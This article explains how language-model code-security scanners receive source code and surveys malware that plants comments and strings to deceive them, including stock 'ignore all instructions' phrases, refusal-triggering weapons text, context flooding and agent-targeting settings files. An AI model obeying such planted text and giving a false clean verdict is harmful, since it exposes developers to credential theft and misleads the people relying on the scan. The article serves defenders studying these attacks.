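# Automated code-security scanning with language models and the risk of adversarial comments and strings

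## How source code reaches a language model during a security scan

Automated code-security scanning uses software to examine source code, the human-readable text of a program, for anything that could harm the people who run it. For more than two decades, most scanners have used fixed rules that describe dangerous patterns, and have reported each place where the code matches one. Many newer scanners give the code to a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues, and ask it in ordinary language whether the code is safe. Source code also contains a good deal of ordinary language, including comments that programmers write to explain their work, and attackers can write comments too. Here, adversarial text means a comment, string or other natural-language text that someone places in code to influence a model that processes it.

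### Accidental flaws and deliberate malware

A scan may look for vulnerabilities, malware, or both. Brown and Kadouri (2023), writing for the Open Source Security Foundation, distinguish vulnerable code, which has unintended weaknesses, from malicious code, which is deliberately designed to do harm. A typical vulnerability is a web page that puts a visitor's input straight into a database query, so that a hostile visitor can rewrite the query. A typical piece of malware is a package that copies a developer's passwords when installed from a public registry such as npm, where JavaScript programmers share code.

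Finding a vulnerability mostly means working out what the code allows. Malware is harder to identify because its individual operations are often ordinary. For example, a backup tool and a password thief both read files and send them over a network. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) calls this the ambiguity between capability and intent, and sorts detectors by the evidence they use to resolve it. Detectors may analyse the code without running it, run it and record its behaviour, fit a statistical classifier to past examples, or prompt a language model to interpret the code. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues explain that they use a language model at Datadog, a software-monitoring company, mainly to judge intent. They say rule-based tools catch known bad patterns but cannot tell a legitimate change of permissions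 from an abusive one.

Programmers also use comments to state their intentions, so comments can help a scanner judge intent. Someone who introduces a vulnerability by accident has no motive to lie in the comments, but a malware author does, and so does someone who wants a vulnerability to go unnoticed. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) considers an insider who adds a deceptive comment so that the reviewing model overlooks a vulnerability, and an outside component that already contains both the vulnerability and the comment.

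### One file, from repository to verdict

Suppose a project contains a file called `visits.py`. A model can judge the file only if the scanner selects it, and few scanners send a model everything. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* analyses only the files that a proposed change touches, and its users can exclude whole directories. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that selects code much more narrowly. It extracts every function in a project and keeps those that outside input can reach. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, this step cut 15,232 functions to 390. A language model then cut the 390 to 49 before the main vulnerability check began. Because a model makes this second cut, text in the code could influence it. If either step removes `visits.py`, the lack of a finding is not evidence that the file is safe.

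A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The Datadog system splits a large change into chunks, preferably where a new file begins, otherwise at a line break, and in the middle of a line only as a last resort. The model evaluates each chunk separately. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that when they extended the system to whole packages, oversized inputs were sometimes truncated instead, so the text beyond the limit never reached the model.

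The scanner then assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a simple prompt in which the operator's instructions (act as a malware analyst, decide whether this file is dangerous) come first and the file follows. Anthropic's template for a review command, *security-review.md*, gives the model the role of a senior security engineer, then inserts the names of the modified files, the commit log (the messages that programmers attach to their changes) and the complete diff (a line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes). A long set of instructions follows. Whoever wrote the change therefore controls much of the prompt, including text that isn't code, such as the commit messages.

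The model answers in text, usually in a format the operator specifies. Korda and Evron's scanner prompts the model for one of five findings: vulnerable, bypassable, inconclusive, protected or safe. Thornton's basic prompt specifies a list of vulnerabilities in JSON, a common format for structured data.

An ordinary program turns the model's answer into a decision, and its rules can be simple. In the Datadog system, the most severe chunk determines the verdict, so one malicious chunk among six benign ones gets the whole change classified as malicious. Anthropic's template instructs the model to discard any finding that scores below 8 out of 10 for confidence. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), an experiment with four commercial models, used a program to extract the verdicts and left out answers that did not fit the required format. A live scanner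 can't just leave out such an answer, because it must either let the file through (fail open) or hold it back (fail closed). freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build a Secure AI PR Reviewer* treats the model's output as untrusted, just like the code, and validates it before posting anything.

The scan's decision may be only advisory. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* recommends that teams start with advisory comments on a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a programmer submits for review with a title and description. It recommends making the scan a required check only after tuning. A wrong verdict in an advisory comment misinforms a person, who may still notice the problem, whereas a required check can let the change through or stop it.

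### Four input designs

What a comment can do depends first on whether it reaches the model. Here is a harmless function from `visits.py`:

```python
def mean_wait(minutes):
    """Return the average waiting time."""
    # An empty list has no average.
    if not minutes:
        return "no visits recorded"
    return sum(minutes) / len(minutes)
```

The line that begins with a hash sign is a comment. The text in triple quotes is a docstring, a string at the start of a function that documents it. Python keeps the docstring available while the program runs. "no visits recorded" is a string literal, text that the program uses as a value. `mean_wait` and `minutes` are identifiers, names the programmer was free to choose.

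The simplest design sends the model the whole raw file, including any text unrelated to the program, such as a long block at the top.

A scanner that reviews changes sends the diff. Suppose a programmer edits only the last line of `mean_wait`, to round the result. Git, which records the history of most repositories, shows three unchanged lines on each side of an edit by default. The model therefore receives the comment, the test for an empty list and the string literal, but not the docstring. Git usually repeats the function's opening line as a heading, so the model receives the names in it too. Which comments fall inside those three lines is largely accidental when the programmer is honest, but an attacker who writes the change can make sure the model receives a piece of text by putting it in the added lines. Lamb and colleagues also send details such as the author and the type of repository,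 and Anthropic's template adds the commit messages.

Other scanners use a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of code, to extract functions one at a time, leaving out the README file and other documentation. Extractors differ in how they treat comments. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) removes comments and preprocessor directives from C and C++ functions on the grounds that they do not affect program behaviour, though some directives do, such as `#define`, which can substitute one piece of code for another. The same treatment would delete the comment in `mean_wait` but leave the docstring, the string literal and the names. An extractor that copies the function's source unaltered would also keep the comment.

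*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that many real vulnerabilities depend on information outside the function being scanned, such as what a called function does with its input, and that a model cannot tell safe code from vulnerable code without that information. Designers have responded by adding context. The interprocedural experiment compared prompts containing only a function with prompts that also included the functions it calls or the functions that call it. Korda and Evron's scanner adds called functions from anywhere in the repository, by default down to three levels of calls. Each addition improves the model's chance of understanding the code but also increases the amount of text in the prompt that somebody else wrote.

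An agent is a language model with tools that let it open files itself. In *DREA* (2026), a stronger model forms a hypothesis about a vulnerability and directs a cheaper one to fetch the relevant code from the repository. Doutre and colleagues give their agent a map of a package, with file paths, file sizes and the locations of named functions, and a tool that reads chosen lines of a chosen file. Across their collection of malicious packages, accuracy after allowing for failed runs was 95.2%, compared with 94.1% for the original arrangement, which gave the model everything. It is hard to predict what an agent will read, because it selects files as it runs. It can read documentation as well as code, including comments in files that no one thought to scan.

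| Part of the code | Whole file | Change to the last line | Extracted function, comments removed | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Yes | Yes | No | If it opens those lines |
| Docstring | Yes | No | Yes | If it opens those lines |
| String literal | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it opens those lines |
| Identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, even from a map of the files |
| Separate README | No | Only if the change edits it | No | If it opens the file |

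Real scanners mix these designs. Korda and Evron's scanner starts from extracted functions, but at later stages its model can search the codebase and read other functions. In such a system, stripping comments at the start does not keep them from the model unless the tool the model uses to read code strips them too.

### Why a model reads what a compiler ignores

A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, handles each kind of text in a fixed way. The Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* describes the first step in Python, where a tokenizer cuts the file into tokens such as names, numbers, strings and operators for the parser to work on. Comments are "ignored by the syntax", except for a comment in the first two lines that declares the file's character encoding. Deleting the comment from `mean_wait` therefore leaves the function's behavior unchanged,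 while deleting the string literal changes it.

Language models also work on tokens, but these are short pieces of text that need not match the units of Python's grammar. The comment becomes tokens just as the return statement does, and all of them can affect the model's answer. This is usually an advantage, because a comment may explain that another part of the program has already checked the input, and the model can compare that explanation with the code.

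The operator's instructions reach the model in the same form as the code being scanned. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with the database query described earlier. A web developer can send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately (a parameterised query), and the database will then never execute the input as a command. A prompt has no such separation, because inside a model, David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted part of a prompt or by training a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but neither method guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the untrusted part.

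Cohen calls prompt injection the same old mistake as SQL injection, an attack on databases. David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be fully fixed, while prompt injection may never be. They agree about the mechanism, but David C seems to be right about the remedy, because Cohen's own recommendation to mark off the file and label it as data reduces the risk without removing it.

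Indirect prompt injection means influencing a model through material it processes rather than through its user's instructions. The attacker needs only to write code that the scanner will read, and doesn't need access to the scanner itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a model will score.

Adversarial text can also be a false statement of fact rather than an instruction, such as a claim that a security team has already approved the code. Thornton treats such comments as a form of indirect injection but notes that they differ from the usual kind because reviewers expect to find comments in code and the model often cannot verify them. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still treat a false comment as true.

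### Four possible harms

Attackers usually want the model to complete its review and pass bad code as safe. Scanners that work in stages are vulnerable to this at the first stage. In the system that Doutre and colleagues describe, a cheap model screens everything, and a stronger agent investigates only what that model finds suspicious. Code that gets past the first model never reaches the agent, so the designers made the first stage especially cautious.

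An attacker may simply try to stop the model from giving a verdict. Many commercial models have a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks forbidden subjects. Cohen describes a malicious npm package that opened with text meant to trigger such a filter and end the scan in a refusal. If the program at the end of the pipeline treats "no answer" as "nothing found", it lets the package through.

Code can also fail to reach the model because the input is too long for the context window. Lamb and colleagues call very large pull requests a well-known way to sneak in malicious lines. Splitting the input into chunks helps, but their system has to cap the number of chunks so that a scan finishes. Korda and Evron cite studies in which models became less accurate when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input, so padding may help an attacker even when every line fits in the context window.

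Agents can also cause harm even when their verdict is correct. Microsoft warns that review agents read pull-request titles, descriptions and comments from strangers, and that this text could lead an agent to take an unwanted action, possibly while it has access to tools and secret keys. Anthropic fixed the specific flaw that Microsoft had reported in May 2026. Anthropic also states that its Security Reviewer is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests.

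### Detection rate and miss rate

The detection rate is the share of truly vulnerable or malicious samples that a scanner flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. If a scanner checks 20 malicious packages, flags 17, calls two clean and returns no answer on the last, its detection rate is 85% and its miss rate is 15%. Leaving out the unanswered case would raise the detection rate to 17 in 19, or about 89%. The gap is small here, but an attacker who can provoke refusals can widen it, and a published score that leaves out unanswered cases would hardly change.

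Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either figure. If the same scanner wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless packages, it is right about 948 packages, or 94.8%, which is lower than the 98% it would score by never flagging anything. Lamb and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy above 99.3% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless samples that the scanner correctly passes. A balanced accuracy of 93.5% is compatible with a detection rate as low as 87%, although their system did catch every malicious commit in a separate set from known npm attacks. For whole packages, Doutre and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.5%, which is a miss rate of 4.5%.

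To isolate the effect of adversarial text, an experimenter has to scan the same samples with and without it. If the scanner above flags 15 of the 20 malicious packages once they contain the text, its miss rate has risen from 15% to 25%, and the text accounts for at most those ten percentage points. Detection rates without adversarial text vary widely between models. Thornton tested models on 100 short vulnerable programs without comments. The five commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the flaws, and three open-source models detected 53% to 72%.

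Experimenters also differ over what counts as a detection. Thornton's program searched the model's response for a keyword that fitted the known flaw. This method is consistent and requires few resources, but it could count a response as a detection because it repeated a word from a comment. *Antaeus* (2026) cautions that a tool may flag the right function for the wrong reason, and *DREA* separately scores whether the model's explanation matches the documented flaw.

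## Adversarial text found in real malicious code

Security companies began reporting adversarial text in malware in 2025. By autumn 2026, they had found it in packages on two public registries and in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a Ukrainian target.

### Early attempts

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) surveys 84 samples of such malware that the security research group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman counts FRUITSHELL as the first. This short script in PowerShell, a Windows command language, opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the victim's computer. In a two-line comment at the top, its author tells any model that the file needs no analysis and describes the script as a harmless arithmetic exercise, though it does no such arithmetic.

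Whoever wrote FRUITSHELL may not have been a criminal. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, while Google's threat researchers, cited by Fetterman, reported it in active use. Both can be right, since attackers can use testers' tools. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so people were copying the comment by itself. They evidently thought it was worth including, but copying it takes almost no effort, and they may never have checked whether it worked.

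In June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a compiled program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Strings survive compilation, and Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes one in Skynet containing an order to a language model to ignore all earlier instructions, take on an unrelated task and report that the file contains no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued analyzing it. Skynet looked unfinished, because it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point could only guess why the program's author had included the text.

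The npm package `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2` was working malware that posed as an add-on for ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript. When a developer installed it, a script automatically collected the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) and sent them to the attacker. Koi, a security company, reported in late 2025 that the attacker had also used a string in version 1.2.1 to urge any model to forget what it knew and accept the code as legitimate and tested. The program never used the string. Stripping comments would not have hidden it from a model, because it was a string literal.

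The Hacker News (2025) gives February 2024 as the package's upload date, which could make this the oldest case, but the string may have been added much later. A project of the Open Source Security Foundation flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious on 20 February 2024, and the attacker kept publishing new versions up to 1.2.1. Koi mentions the string only in version 1.2.1 and gives no date for that version.

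The package had nearly 17,000 downloads when Koi described it and 18,988 when The Hacker News did. npm never removed any version, and the vulnerability databases that listed 1.1.6 did not list later versions. This explains the package's long run more simply than the string does. Koi did not know whether the string had ever fooled a scanner, but its own product flagged the package because of the string.

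### Notices to AI reviewers on Cloudflare Workers

In March 2026 analysts at Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, noticed a surge of scripts that tunnelled VPN and proxy traffic through its computers. The scripts ran on Workers, a service that lets customers run small programs on Cloudflare's network. One script contained thousands of lines of repetitive comments telling AI code reviewers that the code was routine and safe, evidently to make them classify it as harmless. The comments were in English and several other languages, including Croatian and Estonian.

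The comments backfired, because the analysts flagged the script as an anomaly during routine work. Cloudflare (2026) treats the tunnels as abuse of its platform, which is less serious than password theft. The company later tested similar comments in a controlled experiment, where they helped the attacker against some models and backfired with others.

### The weapons texts of June 2026

Shai-Hulud is a family of self-spreading programs, or worms, that steal developers' credentials and use them to publish infected versions of the developers' packages. In early June 2026, a branch called Hades reached PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to SC Media, the security company Socket first reported it on 7 June, after finding 37 infected files across 19 packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* soon added 23 more.

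An infected package typically downloads Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to run a file called `_index.js`. Socket describes a large block comment at the top of this file, with fake system instructions and material on subjects that models refuse to discuss. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, identifies the subjects as nuclear and biological weapons. The code below the comment steals keys for services including GitHub, npm, PyPI and cloud platforms. StepSecurity, another security company, found that the malware also checks whether the victim has cancelled a stolen GitHub token and, if so, deletes the victim's files. The comment seems to be a recent addition to the worm. Zscaler compared several Shai-Hulud waves and recorded text aimed at scanners in the Hades wave but not in those that spread through Red Hat packages and code editors.

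Socket and StepSecurity disagree about what the comment was for. Socket thinks its author mainly wanted to provoke refusals, though it might also cause confusion or a premature verdict. StepSecurity describes an instruction to ignore the obfuscated code, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. The two companies were almost certainly looking at the same text, since both list version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, a machine-learning package, and StepSecurity found an identical payload in the related packages. The comment most likely contains both kinds of text. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* also mentions a claim that the model is running without safety rules, which could serve either purpose. Defenders have to plan for both, because treating a refusal as a failed scan does not protect against a false clean verdict.

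JFrog's sample, which Cohen described on 15 June, was a different file. Cohen found it in an npm package as `index.js`. It ran through a preinstall hook, a command that npm executes before installing a package. Socket's `_index.js` came in PyPI packages and ran when Python started or imported the package. The two files belong to related campaigns and use the same trick. The text in Cohen's sample imitates classified documents about weapon systems and contains no request for a clean verdict.

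Cohen writes that this text was "not a comment", whereas Socket describes a block comment. They could be describing different files, but Cohen's phrase is hard to take literally. A JavaScript engine checks the syntax of a whole file before running any of it, so a paragraph of bare English at the top would have stopped the malware from running. The text must have been inside a comment or a string. Cohen probably meant that it was not an ordinary comment explaining code. A defender would still want to know whether it was in a comment or a string, because comment stripping removes only comments.

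Hades contains a second kind of adversarial text. StepSecurity found that it plants files in the settings of 14 AI coding tools, including Claude and Copilot. The files contain instructions or automatic commands that start the malware when a developer opens the project with an assistant. They target agents that write code, but an agent that reviews an infected project might load them too.

### Flooding the context window

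On 16 June 2026 Socket reported an npm package that combined prompt injection, comments that trigger safety filters, obfuscated JavaScript and context flooding, which means padding a file with useless text to fill the model's context window. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, an article mainly about a later case, describes a short stock phrase repeated tens of thousands of times in the package's main file, ahead of the malicious script. A scanner that truncates files or caps the number of chunks could therefore fail to pass the script to its model, but a rule-based tool can easily flag such a file for its size and repetition.

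It is unclear whether anyone meant to profit from this package. According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses company blog posts, Socket thought it might be closer to protest or trolling. The package is good evidence that somebody has tried context flooding, but it does little to show that criminals rely on it.

Later that month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* on Gaslight, a program that steals data from Macs and contains text meant to make AI-assisted analysis show errors.

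### A script used against a Ukrainian target

The case with the clearest link to a serious attacker came in September 2026, when ESET, an antivirus company, described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script, written in the old Windows scripting language VBScript, downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader (a program that fetches further malware). According to ESET, only UAC-0099 uses MATCHBOIL, so the attribution is based on more than a resemblance between scripts. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group typically targets the transport and energy sectors, and has handed targets on to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

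UAC-0099 included a comment that pretended to ask for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and believes it was meant to trigger a model's guardrail before the model reached the malicious code. Hades had used the same idea three months earlier, with a far longer text. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099 had checked whether the victim's computer was running IDA or Wireshark, programs that analysts use to study malware and network traffic, so the comment extends the group's existing habit of guarding against analysis. ESET infers that the attackers were allowing for an AI system among the target's defences, but the comment alone cannot show that the target had one.

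### The harm each author intended

| Intended harm | Case | Date | Where the text was |
|---|---|---|---|
| False clean verdict | FRUITSHELL | From January 2025 | Comment at the top of a script |
| False clean verdict | Skynet | June 2025 | String in a compiled program |
| False clean verdict | `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2` | Reported late 2025 | Unused string literal |
| False clean verdict | Cloudflare Workers script | March 2026 | Thousands of lines of comments |
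| Refusal, clean verdict or both | Hades packages on PyPI | June 2026 | Block comment at the top of `_index.js` |
| Refusal | JFrog's npm sample | June 2026 | Top of `index.js`, in a comment or string |
| Errors in the analysis | Gaslight | June 2026 | Inside a macOS program |
| Code out of the model's reach | Flooding package on npm | June 2026 | Repeated comments in the main file |
| Unwanted action by an agent | Hades packages on PyPI | June 2026 | Settings files of coding assistants |
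| Refusal | GuardBreaker | September 2026 | Comment in a script |

In every case before June 2026, attackers were trying to get a clean verdict. Attempts to provoke a refusal all came in June or later. Attackers may have found that models had become hard to persuade, and provoking a refusal is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require convincing the model of anything. They may also have copied one another, as the people who reused the FRUITSHELL comment did. But there are so few cases, several of them from the same month and the same family of worms, that the order could easily be a coincidence.

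### How the finders caught them

In several cases the adversarial text exposed the malware. Koi had trained its product to look for code meant to manipulate AI-based tools, and Fetterman's team searches for such text. Cohen recommends treating any injection attempt as evidence that the file is malicious. This is sensible, since honest programmers have little reason to tell a security scanner what to conclude.

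Others who found such code relied on evidence that the adversarial text could not affect. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* describes how attackers uploaded six infected packages in under a minute on 8 June using Bun, an odd tool for publishing Python packages. Endor Labs quarantined all six within 30 minutes. Cohen lists the signals that caught the npm sample without a model. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, but it had an install hook and depended on Bun, and its main file decoded and ran a hidden program. In the Ukrainian case, the national response team CERT-UA had documented the infection chain in July.

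At least one AI-based system also seems to have detected the malware despite the text. Plushcap credits Socket's AI malware detection with identifying the first 37 Hades files. Those files probably carried the same opening comment as the later ones, because the payloads were of the same family. If so, the comment failed to hide them. It is unclear how much a language model contributed to the detection, since such a system can also draw on other signals. Socket also published its AI scanner's correct analysis of a package called `langchain-core-mcp`, but that package came without `_index.js`, so the scanner did not encounter the comment.

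### The limits of incident reports

These cases show that some attackers expect a model to read their code, because the text serves no other purpose. Their confidence is harder to judge, since a comment takes a minute to write and does not interfere with the malware, so an attacker might add one on a slim chance that it will help. GuardBreaker is the clearest sign of a considered choice, because an experienced group included the comment in a live operation.

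The reports cannot show how often the text worked, because they cover only malware that was caught. If a comment caused a scanner to pass a package and nobody examined the package again, the attack went unreported. To calculate a success rate, a scanner's operator would need to know how many files with adversarial text the scanner had checked and how many of them it had passed. Even that rate would include malware that would have passed without the text. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, but that is not an estimate of how many real attacks succeed.

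A malware sample has not necessarily been used in an attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples of malware that involved AI in some way. Only 12 of them (3%) had appeared on computers protected by one of the main products of Palo Alto Networks, which Unit 42 is part of. Most of the samples were demonstrations, tests of security products or submissions by researchers. The share might be different for samples with adversarial text, and Unit 42 can't see computers that run other companies' products. Even so, it would be rash to count Fetterman's 84 samples as 84 attacks, and Skynet in particular looks more like an experiment.

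Most of those who found these samples also sell protection against malware, and Koi's report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of its product. The samples are real, but the number of reports partly reflects growing interest in the subject among vendors and their customers. Companies also publish within days of an attack, so their accounts can conflict. For example, Socket traces the start of the infection in ensmallen to a compiled extension, whereas StepSecurity traces it to a line in an ordinary Python file.

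The largest gap is probably text that nobody recognised as adversarial. To detect such text, a defender must realise that it is there to deceive, so it is not always detectable, as Fetterman argues it is, just because it has to be in plain language that the model can read. Recognising the deception is easy when the text addresses AI reviewers directly or mentions nuclear weapons, and much harder when a comment makes a false but unremarkable claim about the code beside it. Nearly all the cases above are conspicuous, and none involves a planted vulnerability with a reassuring comment, the insider attack that Thornton considers. A reviewer who found one would probably take the comment for a colleague's honest mistake, fix the flaw and never report an attack.

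## Tests of scanners that refuse or return no verdict

Some of the malware authors described above tried to provoke a refusal instead of a clean verdict. Whether that helps them depends on the model's safety filter and on the program that receives the answer.

### How a filter stops an analysis already under way

The filter on a commercial model is often a classifier, a separate AI system that checks both requests and answers. A model writes its answer a few characters at a time, and the classifier can check it as it grows, so the classifier may cut the model off halfway through a correct analysis.

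According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's classifiers can refuse a request before any output or partway through, and developers should discard any partial output. The reply is labeled as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", but it still has the status code 200, which web servers use for successful requests. If the classifier refused before any output, the answer is empty.

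Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also lists an error code for input that fails a validation check, and refusals that the model writes itself in ordinary prose. A program that looks only for errors will miss both the labelled refusals and the model's own, and one that looks only for the label may miss the model's own. Refusals are easier to miss in a large batch, where each refused request comes back marked "succeeded". An overnight scan of 10,000 packages could finish without errors even though the model never assessed some of them.

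### JFrog's test of one malicious file

In June 2026 Cohen gave several models the same file, the npm sample that opens with imitation weapons documents. Cohen used chat websites, direct access through an API (the interface through which other programs use a model), the coding agent Claude Code, and Ollama, which runs open models on a local computer.

Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every form of access. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot finished the analysis and identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen also finished, and each pointed out both the adversarial text and the hidden program.

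Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether the setup had a filter, and hardly at all on which model was smarter. The Gemini results support this, although the chatbot and the API may have used different versions or settings. The blocked answers are better evidence. Cohen could watch them form, and they had already mentioned the suspicious code, the obfuscation and the adversarial text when the filter replaced them with a refusal. The model had therefore found the attack, but the user never received the finding. A finished answer shows only that no filter was triggered, so the setup may still have had one.

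It is less clear what triggered the filters. Cohen blames the weapons text but describes no run without it, and some filters react to malware itself. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter, has a first-hand account of asking Claude Code to explain how the install script in another Shai-Hulud sample stole credentials. The request ended in a policy block. Claude's filter might therefore have blocked JFrog's file even without the weapons text, in which case the attacker gained little by adding it. A second run without the text would have helped to settle this, as would the category attached to each refusal.

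Cohen also considers whether the text has to be at the top of the file. A filter that checks the whole input at once would react to the same text at the end. But if an agent reads the file in order, text at the top can stop it before it reaches any code.

Testing one file on one date isn't enough to estimate a refusal rate for any of these models, but it shows that a filter can hide a correct detection, which is reason enough to plan for refusals. Cohen expected the results to change as companies adjusted their filters, and Anthropic has since adjusted its own. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. That figure covers all kinds of requests in Anthropic's own apps, so it doesn't show what either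 model would do with Cohen's file.

### A test string that forced refusals

For a time, an attacker could stop Claude without raising a forbidden subject, by using a fixed string that Anthropic had published in its documentation. The string made the API return a refusal so that developers could test whether their programs handled refusals, including ones that arrived in the middle of an answer, without writing a request that broke the rules.

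The string worked anywhere in the prompt. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an outsider could put it, such as a support ticket, a log or a document that the model would later retrieve. Frichette shows Claude stopping when it opens a file that contains the string, and cites a case of malware that used the technique. Any workflow that could not continue without the model's answer, such as automated code review, would halt.

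Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers agent systems in which the model's output determines which tools run next. If the model stops at the first step, none of the later checks run and the system collects no evidence, but the record of the run can still look like a normal completion.

The string could also make later requests fail. A model keeps no memory between requests, so a chat program usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. Once the string was in the history, every later request contained it and failed, until someone removed the message or cleared the history. A scanner that reviewed many files in one conversation could return no verdict on any file after the first one that contained the string. Starting a new conversation for each file limits the failures to files that contain the string.

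Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026 and that the string no longer works. Anthropic's current documentation doesn't list the string, and neither does *Streaming refusals*, an earlier version of the same guide from the time of Claude Opus 4.7 (released in April 2026). Developers can still test their programs by feeding them a saved refusal.

Ordinary refusals persist in the same way, since Anthropic still tells developers to reset the conversation after one. Olejnik points out that they are less predictable than the string was, because they depend on the filter's policy and the context. An operator could search incoming files for the string, but ordinary refusals are harder to prevent because nobody can list every passage that might set off a classifier.

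### Answers in the wrong format

A scanner can also return no verdict because the model answers in a form that the next program can't use. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted reassuring comments into malicious Workers scripts. With 1,000 or more comments, two of the three flagship models stopped following the required output format and returned garbled text or refusals. The comments were written to persuade, so an attacker seeking a clean verdict could accidentally prevent any verdict.

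Cloudflare doesn't publish a rate for these failures. It also left out malformed answers when it calculated how detection varied with the share of comments in a file, which can make a scanner look safer than it is. Where comments made up more than half the file, the models flagged the script in 98.9% of valid answers. If one answer in ten had been malformed, a scanner that failed open would have stopped only about 89% of the scripts.

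Operators sometimes cause refusals themselves. Anthropic has a refusal category for requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and a JSON field named "reasoning" is a common cause. A scanner's designer could easily add such a field to get an explanation with each verdict. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead. It recommends no alternative model for this category, so the operator has to change the prompt.

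### From a missing verdict to a decision

The rule that turns an answer into a decision can be a single line of code. Suppose that `answer` contains the word "clean", the word "malicious", or something else:

```python
# Fails open: everything except "malicious" gets through.
allow = (answer != "malicious")

# Fails closed: only "clean" gets through.
allow = (answer == "clean")
```

Both lines look reasonable and give the same result for every valid verdict, so a programmer who tested them only on valid verdicts would not notice a difference.

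| Result of the scan | What the program receives | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid "clean" | A verdict in the right format | Let through | Let through |
| Valid "malicious" | A verdict in the right format | Hold back | Hold back |
| Refusal | A refusal label, or prose where the verdict should be | Let through | Hold back |
| Malformed answer | Text that the program can't interpret | Let through | Hold back |
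| Timeout | No complete answer before the deadline | Let through | Hold back |

The first row shows that failing closed does not prevent a false "clean" verdict. It only stops attackers from using the easier option of getting code through by preventing a verdict.

A scanner's refusal to assess a package can cause harm if other software treats the refusal as a pass and installs the package. If the package stays uninstalled, the refusal does no harm, and the operator knows as much about the package as before. An advisory scan can lead to the same mistake even when no software treats refusals as passes, because a programmer who sees no warning on a pull request may assume that the scanner found nothing.

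Missing verdicts are harder to handle when the code is already running. Cloudflare's scanners, for instance, examine scripts that customers have put on its network. If a script keeps running unless the scanner blocks it, a missing verdict leaves it running, and the system fails open even if nobody chose that rule. To fail closed, the operator would have to suspend a customer's script without any finding against it.

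Operators can avoid some of these hard choices by recording a missing verdict as a separate result, which Olejnik calls "assessment incomplete". Cohen would send such files to static analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the code can run safely) or a person. Operators could also try a second model, since three of the models in JFrog's test analysed the file without interruption.

How a scanner should retry depends on why it got no verdict. Trying again may be enough after a timeout, but Anthropic warns that a refused request will usually be refused again by the same model. Its API can instead pass the request to a different Claude model automatically. This only works for refusals by a classifier, so the scanner still has to handle overloads and server errors. If the second model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal.

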